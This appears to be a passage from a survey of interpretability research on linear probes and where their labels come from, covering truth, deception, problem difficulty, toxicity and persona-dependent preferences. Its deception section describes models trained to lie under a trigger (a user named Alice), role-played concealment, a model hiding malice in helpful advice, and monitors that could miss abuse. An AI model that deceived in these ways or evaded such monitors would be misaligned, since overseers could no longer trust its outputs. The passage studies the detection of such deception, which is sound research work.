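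To tell whether a probe has found a trait or a writing style, a researcher would need texts in which the usual style doesn't accompany the trait, such as expert advice full of slang or a confused question in formal prose. Using texts from more than one writer also helps. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) had two different models write stories about the same 171 emotions without naming them. One model's stories averaged about 215 words and the other's 144, so the models' writing habits differed. A probe that learned only one model's habits should do worse on the other's stories.

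If the probed model didn't write any of the texts, the labels encode another model's concept. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, again without the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The researchers then computed a direction for each emotion in the activations of a small Llama model. These directions show how the Llama model's activations differ between the kinds of story Claude wrote, and they may not match Llama's own concept of each emotion.

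For toxicity, a researcher would ask the model for toxic and harmless comments and label each comment by the kind requested. But a model trained to avoid abuse may refuse to write toxic comments or write only mild insults. The probe could then learn to recognise refusals and mild insults.

### Changing the definition and training again

A researcher can also keep the texts and activations, change the labelling rule and train a new probe. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) did this with truth in 16 models. Besides true and false statements, it used statements about fictional things, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and about invented names that no model could have seen, such as the city of "Norminsk".

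Their original probe separated true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one other kind of statement as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of the true statements it classified differently. As a control, they did the same with random numbers that had the same average and spread as real activations.

| Items relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
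|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Relabelling meaningless numbers, the control, had almost the same effect as the 8.2% for fiction, and it had a larger effect than fiction on the other two subjects. The 8.2% is therefore not good evidence that fiction disturbs how the model represents truth. Only the invented names clearly exceeded the control, most of all in word definitions.

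The reason is probably where the statements lie in the activations. Statements with invented names lie close to both true and false ones, so a probe can hardly group them with the true statements without running its boundary through the middle of all three groups. Fictional statements lie much further away, so a probe can easily put them on either side of its boundary.

A large change in a probe's direction may mean little. Suppose the activations contain just two numbers: t, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f, which is 1 for fictional statements and 0 for the rest. The score t − 2f is positive only for true statements that aren't fictional. If we relabel all fictional statements as true, the score t + 2f matches the new labels. The direction has turned by 127 degrees, but the probe still classifies every nonfictional statement the same way.

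If a probe's direction moves when its labels change, the probe has fit its labels, as it was trained to do. The model and its activations stayed the same, so the movement can't reflect a change in the model. Dies and colleagues interpret the changed verdicts as weaknesses in how models represent truth. The results support a narrower claim, that a linear probe can't group invented statements with true ones without misclassifying many of the true ones. A direction that hardly moves doesn't prove that the probe found a concept, since it may track a cue in the wording that all the definitions share.

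Dies and colleagues leave disputed and opinion-based claims to future work. For toxicity, a researcher could relabel insults to politicians' supporters as harmless and train a new probe. If the new probe classifies those insults as harmless but still classifies threats and slurs as before, the activations distinguish political insults from other abuse, and a probe can follow either definition. The experiment would not show which definition the model uses, if either.

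### Deception, where the convenient label is the wrong one

A label for deception can differ a lot from deception itself. The convenient label is the instruction to be honest or deceptive, as in the earlier lie-detector example. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as its response. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model was given. In the examples labelled "deceptive", the model may therefore be stating something true that it didn't choose to write.

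Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in this way and found that the probes' performance depended heavily on the wording of the two instruction prompts. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception elsewhere, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

Labels that come from instructing a model to be honest or deceptive can also encode obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on sums in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer followed it. Three probes trained with honest and deceptive instructions had AUROCs between 0.07 and 0.17 for truth on these items, which means they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. A probe trained on plain true and false statements also scored 0.07, so changing the label source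 doesn't always remove the problem.

A safety researcher usually wants to know whether the model asserted something it believes is false, and often whether it did so to mislead someone. To label an example this way, the researcher has to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way, for three main reasons.

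A model may make a false statement by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened. For example, training can make a model give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, without the model planning to make Alice believe anything.

The model may also be playing a part. In one test scenario, the model is a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it treated the exchange as fiction. If so, its false statements may not be lies, just as an actor's false lines on stage aren't lies to the audience.

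The third difficulty is that a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicted what it would normally say, but may have been sincere. In the role-play scenarios, by contrast, the model almost always returned to its usual identity when asked to stop pretending.

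Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception removes the need to establish intent. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but think similar problems remain, because the researcher still has to know what the model believes when it speaks.

#### Asking first in a neutral setting

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reply to this argument by labelling known falsehoods and stating when they will attribute a belief to a model. They do so on three grounds. The first is clear evidence in the conversation, such as a search result the model has just read. The second is training that the model could have completed successfully only by absorbing the claim. The third is the model's answer in a neutral setting, if that answer changes only after the researcher adds pressure to say something else.

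For this third ground, they asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and generated up to 16 responses to each question. This gave them pairs of responses, one in which the model kept its original answer and one in which it abandoned it. They removed responses that mentioned the "answer key" so that the visible response wouldn't give away the label.

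Other researchers use shorter checks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks for a model's belief three times without pressure, and von Klinski and colleagues take five answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. Checks with more answers are harder to pass. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time and its answers are independent, the question passes a three-answer check with probability 0.73, a five-answer check with probability 0.59 and a ten-answer check with probability 0.35.

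The ten-answer rule deals well with guesses and wavering, but it can't show that the model still holds its belief after seeing the hint. Someone who changes their answer after seeing an answer key may have changed their mind. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this by asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. They can check its reply against what it did in the neutral trials. They say their approach avoids many, but not all, of the problems that Smith and colleagues raised.

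Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out a circularity in any such check in *Did you lie?*. To prove that a model secretly believes something, a researcher must detect the belief in some setting, which is already a form of lie detection. The labelled examples will therefore leave out beliefs that a model conceals in every setting.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing whose belief determines the label. If a model playing a flat-earther calls the Earth flat, they label the statement a lie because the default assistant would deny it. Users read the same false claim whether or not the character is sincere. A toxicity researcher has to make a similar choice, since a model playing a drill sergeant may treat insults differently from the default assistant.

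Researchers could also use the neutral setting to approximate M for toxicity, by asking the model ten times whether a comment is toxic, with no user to please, and keeping the comments for which it gives the same answer every time. They would have to omit the step in which von Klinski's and Cooney's teams discard questions that the model answers incorrectly in the neutral setting, which those teams do so that the false answers they study are lies rather than mistakes. If a toxicity researcher did the same, treating the crowd's majority as the correct answer, the filter would delete the entire disagreement set.

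Even without that step, requiring ten identical answers removes many borderline comments, where people's and models' standards are most likely to differ. Consistency also can't separate M from J, because a confident estimate of public opinion would be just as consistent.

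## Comparing two label sources on the same items

With a second set of labels, a researcher can train one probe on each set and compare the probes' scores, but the comparison is fair only if both sets cover the same items. Mathematics problems are the best test available because a problem that is hard for students can be easy for a language model, and researchers can measure difficulty for both by counting correct answers.

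### Two kinds of difficulty on different problems

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 language models to predict problem difficulty. The difficulty scores come from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024). For problems from American mathematics contests, Ding and colleagues started from the published percentage of students who solved each one. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they used the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard.

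They converted both kinds of result into difficulty scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives a test-taker of ability θ the following chance of solving a problem of difficulty b:

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly. If guessing is impossible, a test-taker whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which falls to 27% for a problem one unit harder.

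Lugoloobi and Russell scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if a probe puts the problems in the same order as the labels and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best probe reached 0.88 for the contest problems but only 0.58 for GSM8K. They concluded that models represent how difficult a problem is for people much better than how difficult it is for models.

However, the two sets of labels cover different problems, and this alone could produce the gap. The contest problems range from how fast two people can frost cupcakes to how many distinct integers can fit in a 16 × 16 table under certain rules, whereas GSM8K contains only school arithmetic. A wide range of difficulty makes problems easier to rank. Suppose half the problems come from one contest and half from another, and every problem in the second is harder than every problem in the first. A probe that only distinguished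 the two contests would reach a rank correlation of 0.87.

The GSM8K labels pool the results of other models, so they also don't measure difficulty for the probed model. Even if the probed model represented exactly which problems it would fail, a probe that read this perfectly would score badly against these labels if the other models failed different problems.

The same flaw affects an experiment on training. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They trained new probes after every step. The probes for student difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for the GSM8K labels got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to 50%. After adjusting for the number of training steps, the model's test accuracy tended to be higher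 when the student difficulty probes were better, and slightly lower when the GSM8K probes were better.

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that training strengthens the human signal and overwrites a noisy one. But the GSM8K labels stayed fixed while the model changed, so the falling scores may only mean that the model came to resemble the leaderboard models less. The probe results also come from a single training run, and consecutive versions of a model are too similar to provide much independent evidence.

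### The same contest problems with both labels

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fixed both issues. They used the same contest problems for both labels and replaced the leaderboard results with the probed model's own success rate, the share of its attempts that gave the right answer. They took activations before the model began its answer, trained the probes on 640 problems and tested them on 2,975 others. Their main text baseline predicted the labels from the words in each problem.

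The table gives the rank correlations. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Model | Student difficulty: probe | Student difficulty: text baseline | Own success: probe | Own success: text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
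| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Student difficulty is still easier to predict than the model's own success, but much of that advantage is already present in the wording of the items. The probes' correlations exceed the text baseline's by 0.09 to 0.15 for student difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success. The larger gain for the model's success doesn't show that the activations add more information about it, because the baseline for student difficulty is higher and so harder to improve on. Measured by squared correlation, which is the share of variation in rank explained, the gain is larger for student difficulty in three of the five rows.

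A probe for student difficulty could still benefit from recognising the contest. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes a suitable control from a study of planning problems. The control tests each probe on a type of task absent from its training data, and compares it with a baseline that uses only the task each problem belongs to. For the contest problems, a researcher could train on five contests and test on the sixth.

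Researchers should also check where their labels come from. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained difficulty probes in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, using a dataset whose labels they describe as human annotations. But He, Liang and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, explain in *DeepMath-103K* that each label is the average of six ratings by GPT-4o, so the probes learned another model's ratings. After controlling for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first word, the probe's rank correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for one Qwen model, and to 0.43 and 0.29 for two other models. Topic is part of what makes a problem hard, so this control may remove too much, but much of the original 0.85 clearly came from these three factors.

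### Which difficulty predicts the model's failures

Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high changed the labels based on its own success but not the student labels. The model went from solving 60% of the contest problems to solving 84%, judged by its most common answer in five attempts. The rank correlation between student difficulty and the difficulty predicted by the own-success probe fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

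Lugoloobi and colleagues then tested which measure better predicted whether the model's most common answer would be wrong. A probe trained on the model's results predicted this better than student difficulty did at every level of effort. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on 640 examples of the model's successes and failures, while the student scores contain no information about the model. But the text baseline was trained on the same examples, and its AUROC was 0.69 at low effort and 0.63 at high effort, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for the probe. The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will answer correctly that neither student difficulty nor a simple analysis of the wording provides.

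Reasoning length matches student difficulty more closely. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A researcher who used reasoning length to label difficulty for the model would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who used its success rate. The same could happen with toxicity if a model adds warnings to comments that people dislike but refuses to repeat a different set of comments.

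### What steering adds

Neither correlation shows that the model uses the direction a probe found. To test this, Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction for student difficulty. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every difficulty, shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy.

In their example, the model repeated the word "legitim" until it ran out of space when it wasn't steered, and produced a normal solution when steered towards "easy". Steering may simply have stopped the repetition, in which case steering in some other direction might also have helped.

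Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained a probe to predict how long a model would reason about a problem. They then pushed the activations of Qwen3.5-4B along the probe's direction and, as a control, along a random direction. The probe's readings in later layers moved as expected with the probe's direction and hardly moved with the random one. If reasoning length had followed those readings, pushing towards "hard" would have produced reasoning about 30% to 45% longer than pushing towards "easy". The actual difference was about 0.1%.

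That experiment used one layer and one strength, and the probe seems to need 20 to 50 directions to read difficulty well, so a broader change might still have an effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on a handful of tasks. Steering along a correctness probe's direction changed the model's outputs but didn't change its success as intended.

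### How noisy labels lower a correlation

The lower correlations for own success might suggest that models represent it only weakly. But a success rate estimated from a few attempts depends partly on luck, and no probe can predict luck. The limit is

observed correlation ≤ true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is what the researcher would find with perfect measurements. Reliability is the share of the variation in the labels that reflects real differences between problems. With K attempts per problem,

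reliability = V ÷ (V + E/K)

where V is the variance of the true success rates, and E is the average of p(1 − p) over all problems, with p the true success rate on each. The limit strictly applies to ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations.

GPT-OSS-20B made five attempts per problem. Suppose its true success rates at high effort average 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then V is 0.04 and E is 0.8 − 0.8² − 0.04, or 0.12. The reliability is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.12 ÷ 5), or 0.625, and its square root is 0.79. Even a perfect reading of the model's true success rate would correlate with the measured rate at only about 0.79, and the observed correlation of 0.40 would correspond to a true correlation of at least 0.51.

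Noise may also explain part of the decline as effort rises. Suppose that at low effort the success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 35 points. The problems then differ more from one another than at high effort, so the square root of reliability is higher, at 0.92. If the true correlation were the same at both levels, the observed value would fall from 0.58 to about 0.50. It actually fell to 0.40, so under these assumptions noise accounts for a little under half of the decline. Noisier training labels also make the probe less accurate, which could explain some of its apparent drift away from student difficulty.

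The two Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, so noise can't explain much of their gap. With the same assumed success rates as in the high-effort example, the limit would be 0.97 instead of 0.79. For noise alone to reduce 0.85 to 0.64 in a model that solves half the problems on average, its success rates would need a standard deviation of only about 8 points across problems. Such a small spread is implausible for a collection that ranges from easy problems about cupcakes to tournament questions.

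Even the Qwen result doesn't show that the model's variable is weaker. A model's success may depend on whether it finds a good method while reasoning, and the activations before its first word may not yet contain that information. When a model solves nearly everything, many problems share the same label, so there is little to rank. A correlation measures how well a probe predicts a label, and a model could rely heavily on a variable that predicts its success only moderately well.

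### When a probe beats the model's own answers

A probe can also disagree with the model's own answer about the same item. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) studied this with search results in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*. Human assessors had graded 11,386 passages from 0 to 3 on how well each answered a query. Six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded the same passages. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations from just before each answer, and tested the probes on queries left out of the training data.

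The probes agreed with the human grades better than the models' own answers did in 12 of 18 comparisons. These comparisons used either the full grading scale or one of two cutoffs for relevance, grade 1 or grade 2. For Aya-Expanse-8B, for instance, Cohen's kappa was 0.38 for the probe and 0.24 for the model's answers with the cutoff at grade 1.

Bernardelle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what models represent and what they express, in which a model has a good internal estimate of relevance and distorts it when it answers. But the probe learned from human grades, while the model received only a prompt. The probe may therefore itself have constructed the assessors' category, and the model's answers may correctly express its own standard of relevance.

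A third explanation is that some models' probes may mainly have learned how strictly the assessors graded. Aya gave a 2 or 3 to 58% of the passages it graded, whereas the assessors gave those grades to only 15%. Llama and Gemma also gave too many high grades, and these three were the only models whose probes beat their answers in every comparison. Qwen2.5-7B used the grades in nearly the same proportions as the assessors, and its answers beat its probe in all three comparisons.

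A researcher can check this by using the same training labels to adjust the model's grades, for example by finding new cut-offs for its average expected grade. If the adjusted grades agree with the assessors as well as the probe does, the researcher need not assume that the model had a better estimate than its grades showed. If the probe still agrees better, trying better prompts without human labels can help separate the other two readings, since a suppressed estimate might appear in the model's output under a different prompt.

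### What carries over to toxicity

The basic design carries over directly. A researcher can label the same comments with the crowd's votes and the model's choices, train a probe on each, and give each its own text baseline. The correction for noise matters too, although it may favor the other side. If the ratings of two crowdworkers correlate at 0.3, the average of n workers' ratings has a reliability of

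0.3n ÷ [1 + 0.3(n − 1)]

The average label from four workers has a reliability of 0.63, which limits its correlation with any probe to about 0.79. A model can label each item 50 times at little cost, so its average label can be much more reliable. A probe might appear to follow the model more closely than the crowd only because the crowd's labels contain more chance variation.

Success is a much better label than anything available for toxicity, because an answer key shows whether the model solved a problem. More attempts bring the estimate closer to the true success rate. Asking a model 50 times whether it will polish a comment also reduces random error, but not the bias from refusals unrelated to toxicity.

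A success rate also records only what happens when the model attempts a problem, not the model's evaluation of it. A probe might predict failure from long calculations or an unfamiliar topic even if the model hasn't assessed the problem as hard. Student difficulty is likewise a fact about students' results, whereas a crowd's toxicity label is itself a judgment. The difficulty studies therefore show that one set of activations can support predictions of two different facts. They don't establish that either probe detects an assessment the model has made, which a claim about the model's own view of toxicity would require.

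## Testing a probe for values against the model's own choices

A model's success rate measures what it can do. Its choices between tasks come closer to an evaluation, because a model can prefer a task it does badly and avoid one it does well. A probe trained with those choices as labels is a candidate for M, and no crowdworker's opinion enters its training data.

### From choices to utility scores

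In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B in this way. They showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that put values in conflict.

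These tasks form about 18 million pairs, far too many to try, so the researchers sampled pairs and fitted a utility score μ to each task. The scores give the chance that the model picks task A over task B:

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. If A scores one unit higher, the model picks it 84% of the time, and if A scores two units higher, 98%. The fitted scores are those that make the observed choices most probable. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used about 15 comparisons per task, and repeating the measurement gave scores that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Only differences between scores matter, so a low score means the model usually prefers other tasks, not that it would refuse this one.

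For the probe, Gilg and colleagues showed the model each task alone and took the activations before it began to answer. They then chose w and b to minimise

sum of (μ − w·x − b)² + α|w|²

The last term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 tasks, then tested it on new tasks with utilities from a separate round of choices. The probe's scores correlated with those utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. A probe that had only learned that the model likes mathematics and avoids harmful requests would have done much worse on a new topic. Both probes also beat a text baseline.

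Prediction alone still doesn't show that the probe reads an evaluation. In the earlier report, activations from the base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, predicted the assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63. The base model has no obvious reason to share those preferences. It may represent what a character in a text would want, or ordinary features of tasks that happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences.

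### The changed-preference test

People would probably rank many of these tasks as the model does, since most would rather write a bedtime story than plan a bribe. A researcher can tell the candidates apart by keeping the task fixed and editing the model's instructions to change what it prefers. The edit doesn't change the crowd's label for the task or what people in general think of it, so a probe that reads H or J should give the same output as before. The output of a probe that reads M should change to match the model's new choices.

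Gilg and colleagues began with prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". For tasks on the topic in the prompt, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. They then set the topic against the type of task, for example by giving a mathematics problem about cheese to a model told to hate cheese. The correlation was still 0.86 or higher. The most precise version changed one sentence in a ten-sentence description of a character, so that the character either loved or disliked one subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

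Their most demanding version used an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and filled in a response that complied with each request. They read the probe at the end of each response and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one. As a baseline, they trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from a separate text encoder's output on the same conversations.

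| Average harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The gap for a probe for H would have stayed near −4.52. Instead, the probe on Gemma's activations rated the harmful responses higher, in line with the evil persona's preferences. Its gap moved by 5.67, while the text encoder's moved by 2.22. The wording of the conversation could therefore explain perhaps two-fifths of the probe's change, but not the change of sign.

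The reversal was clean only on Gemma, at the end of the filled-in response. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. When a prompt ordered the model to lie, the baseline text encoder's ranking of true and false statements also flipped, so a reversal in the probe's scores under that prompt would be little evidence about the model's internal evaluation.

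The test also does not rule out one version of J. The prompt about Damien Kross describes a person, and a model could estimate what that person would enjoy. This estimate would reverse under the evil persona just as an evaluation would. The result is therefore evidence against the view that the probe tracks the judgment of people in general, but not against the view that it tracks an estimate of a particular character's judgment.

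A toxicity researcher could run the same test with a prompt that tells the model to regard insults to politicians' supporters as harmless banter. The researcher would first confirm that the model now polishes more of these remarks when asked, since a prompt that doesn't change the model's choices can't test the probe. If the probe measures M, its scores should fall for remarks like the one about the council's defenders, but not for threats or slurs.

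### Changing preferences by training

A prompt adds words to the text, and those words can affect all later activations. Training can change a model's preferences without changing the text. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*. They derived their direction from conversations in which the assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, by comparing activations before and after a paragraph satisfied the rule.

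The researchers then trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That word had the highest score of all the options in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The rise also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word and was about 25 times as large as for control words.

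The changed-preference test suggests that this direction represents an evaluation of the words, but the score rose only when the word appeared in the assistant's own answer, not when it appeared in the user's list. Steering a word in the user's list towards a higher score also didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction tracks the model's confidence in its current course, not how desirable the word is. This interpretation fits the results on mathematics problems, where steering towards high values made the model less likely to stop and correct itself.

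A direction can therefore follow a change in preferences without representing them. A model trained to say "grapefruit" will be more confident after saying it, and a probe for confidence will detect the difference. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether the direction affects the choice before the model makes it.

### Steering the choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues' direction does affect which task Gemma chooses. They added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other task's words, at strengths from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size. Over that range, the chance that the model chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering also worked on pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. They chose the range after seeing the results, so the end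 points are exploratory, but that choice can't explain why the random direction had no effect.

The choice of layer seems to matter a great deal. In the earlier report, steering with a direction found at layer 31 moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the model was already undecided on the pairs tested. The later experiment steered at layer 23, where the effect peaked, although the probe predicted preferences best at around layer 32.

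Two other results limit the claim. On Qwen, where the probe predicted preferences even better, steering at a strength of 5% moved choices by at most 0.06 in a small trial with ten pairs, and much stronger steering moved them by no more than 0.17. On Gemma, steering along the direction can change a choice, but when Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more of them. The direction therefore fails Harding's test for use, which checks whether the output gets worse when the activations carry less of the information. This is probably because Gemma stores its preferences along several directions. The researchers found others that also predicted choices, although only the first worked well on new topics.

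### Preference or compliance?

A persona prompt is also an instruction. Complying with the evil prompt means giving harmful responses, so the direction might track compliance rather than any evaluation. Gilg and colleagues raise this possibility and offer several replies.

Their most direct evidence comes from steering the evil persona, Damien Kross. The model chose whichever task the researchers steered upwards, including harmless tasks that Kross is supposed to hate. If the direction increased compliance with the prompt, adding it anywhere should have pushed the model towards the harmful task. Steering had nearly as large an effect when the persona prompt came earlier in the conversation, separate from the request to choose.

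They also tested characters that needed no prompt, using versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have particular personalities, such as a sarcastic or a poetic one. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. One version, trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, had preferences that correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's preferences but at 0.25 with the probe's scores. The researchers picked the best layer for each character, which favors the probe somewhat.

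Finally, they point to the prompts with competing preferences. A model told that it loves mathematics and hates cheese isn't told how to treat a mathematics problem about cheese, but the probe still tracked the model's choices.

These replies make simple compliance with a persona prompt unlikely, but Gilg and colleagues accept that these don't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how prominent a task is in the context. For instance, the direction might represent what suits the current role. On Gemma, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, but a prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed the difference to −1.84. The role explanation fits this reversal, because a falsehood suits a liar whether or not the model evaluates it as good.

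Tasks that a model completes when asked but almost never picks could help separate these explanations. A direction for suitability should score a tedious formatting job highly because the job suits an assistant's role, while a direction for preference should score it low.

### Whose preferences?

The reversal under the evil persona also makes it harder to say what counts as a model's "own" evaluation. Gilg and colleagues tested the probe from the default assistant on six other personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. If the probe had only recovered the assistant's preferences, it should have predicted each persona's preferences about as well as the assistant's utilities did, but it predicted all six better. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's and at 0.243 with the probe's scores. The probe's prediction is still weak, accounting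 for only about 6% of the variation.

Steering along the same direction moved the choices of all six personas, on average from about 0.05 to about 0.95. In open conversation, steering raised another model's rating of how evil the evil persona was, but left the assistant's rating at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to represent whatever the active character favors.

Some people think of personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had preferences of its own, probes for different personas might all be biased towards them. Gilg and colleagues looked for a bias towards the default assistant's preferences and found no special one. When they applied one persona's probe to another persona, the errors were biased mainly towards the persona that had supplied the training labels. This gives researchers no obvious set of preferences to call the model's own apart from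 those of the active persona, though it doesn't rule out an underlying agent.

A model's representation of which answers are factual can also depend on the role it is playing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The representation flipped back and forth as the model took each side. The researchers attribute this to role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows.

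How far personas share a direction may depend on how they arise. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic. Probes barely transferred between this version and the default assistant, whichever one they were trained on (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Either the training created separate representations or larger models keep personas further apart, but one experiment on one model isn't enough to tell which.

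A researcher who claims to have found M therefore has to specify the persona. This matters to a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model represents a harassing message as abusive. A probe that follows the active persona could show approval while an evil persona writes the message. That reading would be accurate for the persona, but a monitor that treats a high preference score as a sign of safety would miss the abuse. A probe for H would be better for detecting the abuse, if it really ignored the persona.

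### When one variable serves both M and J

The remaining possibility is that a model uses the same variable for its own evaluation and for its estimate of other people's. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers found a direction that separates passages about states such as contentment from passages about states such as dread. Without any steering, a model wrote about two meaningless places with names such as "Zone K7". The researchers then had it process the same text again and added the direction only during the passages about one place. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which place it would continue in.

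The words were identical in every condition, so any difference in choice had to come from the stored activations. In five of seven models, steering towards contentment reliably made the model more likely to choose the steered place, and steering towards dread made it less likely. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, so the finding can't simply be combined with Gilg and colleagues' results on that model.

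The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit. The model's predictions about a third person, who had been to neither place, shifted just as much. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents the place itself as good or bad, and that this affects its predictions about anyone who might choose it.

Changing such a variable would change both the model's choices, which is part of the evidence for M, and its predictions about people, which is part of the evidence for J. A researcher couldn't assign the variable to either from steering alone. They would still need items on which the model's choice differs from its prediction about people, and there may be few of these for some models and topics.

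### Probes for moral concepts

Most probing studies of moral concepts use labelled texts instead of the model's choices. None of the five studies below tested whether a probe's output changes when the model's preferences change. Language models also supplied many of the labels, so the labels often don't record a human concept either.

Human ratings play the largest part in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), which examined whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. The researchers wrote 17 descriptions of good and bad actions and made four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each sentence for morality and for grammar, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). For economic value, the researchers added objects such as watches to the sentences and used retail prices as the standard.

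Many models mixed different kinds of value. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. Larger commercial models mostly kept grammar separate, but GPT-5.4 Nano's price ratings still correlated with its morality ratings at 0.46.

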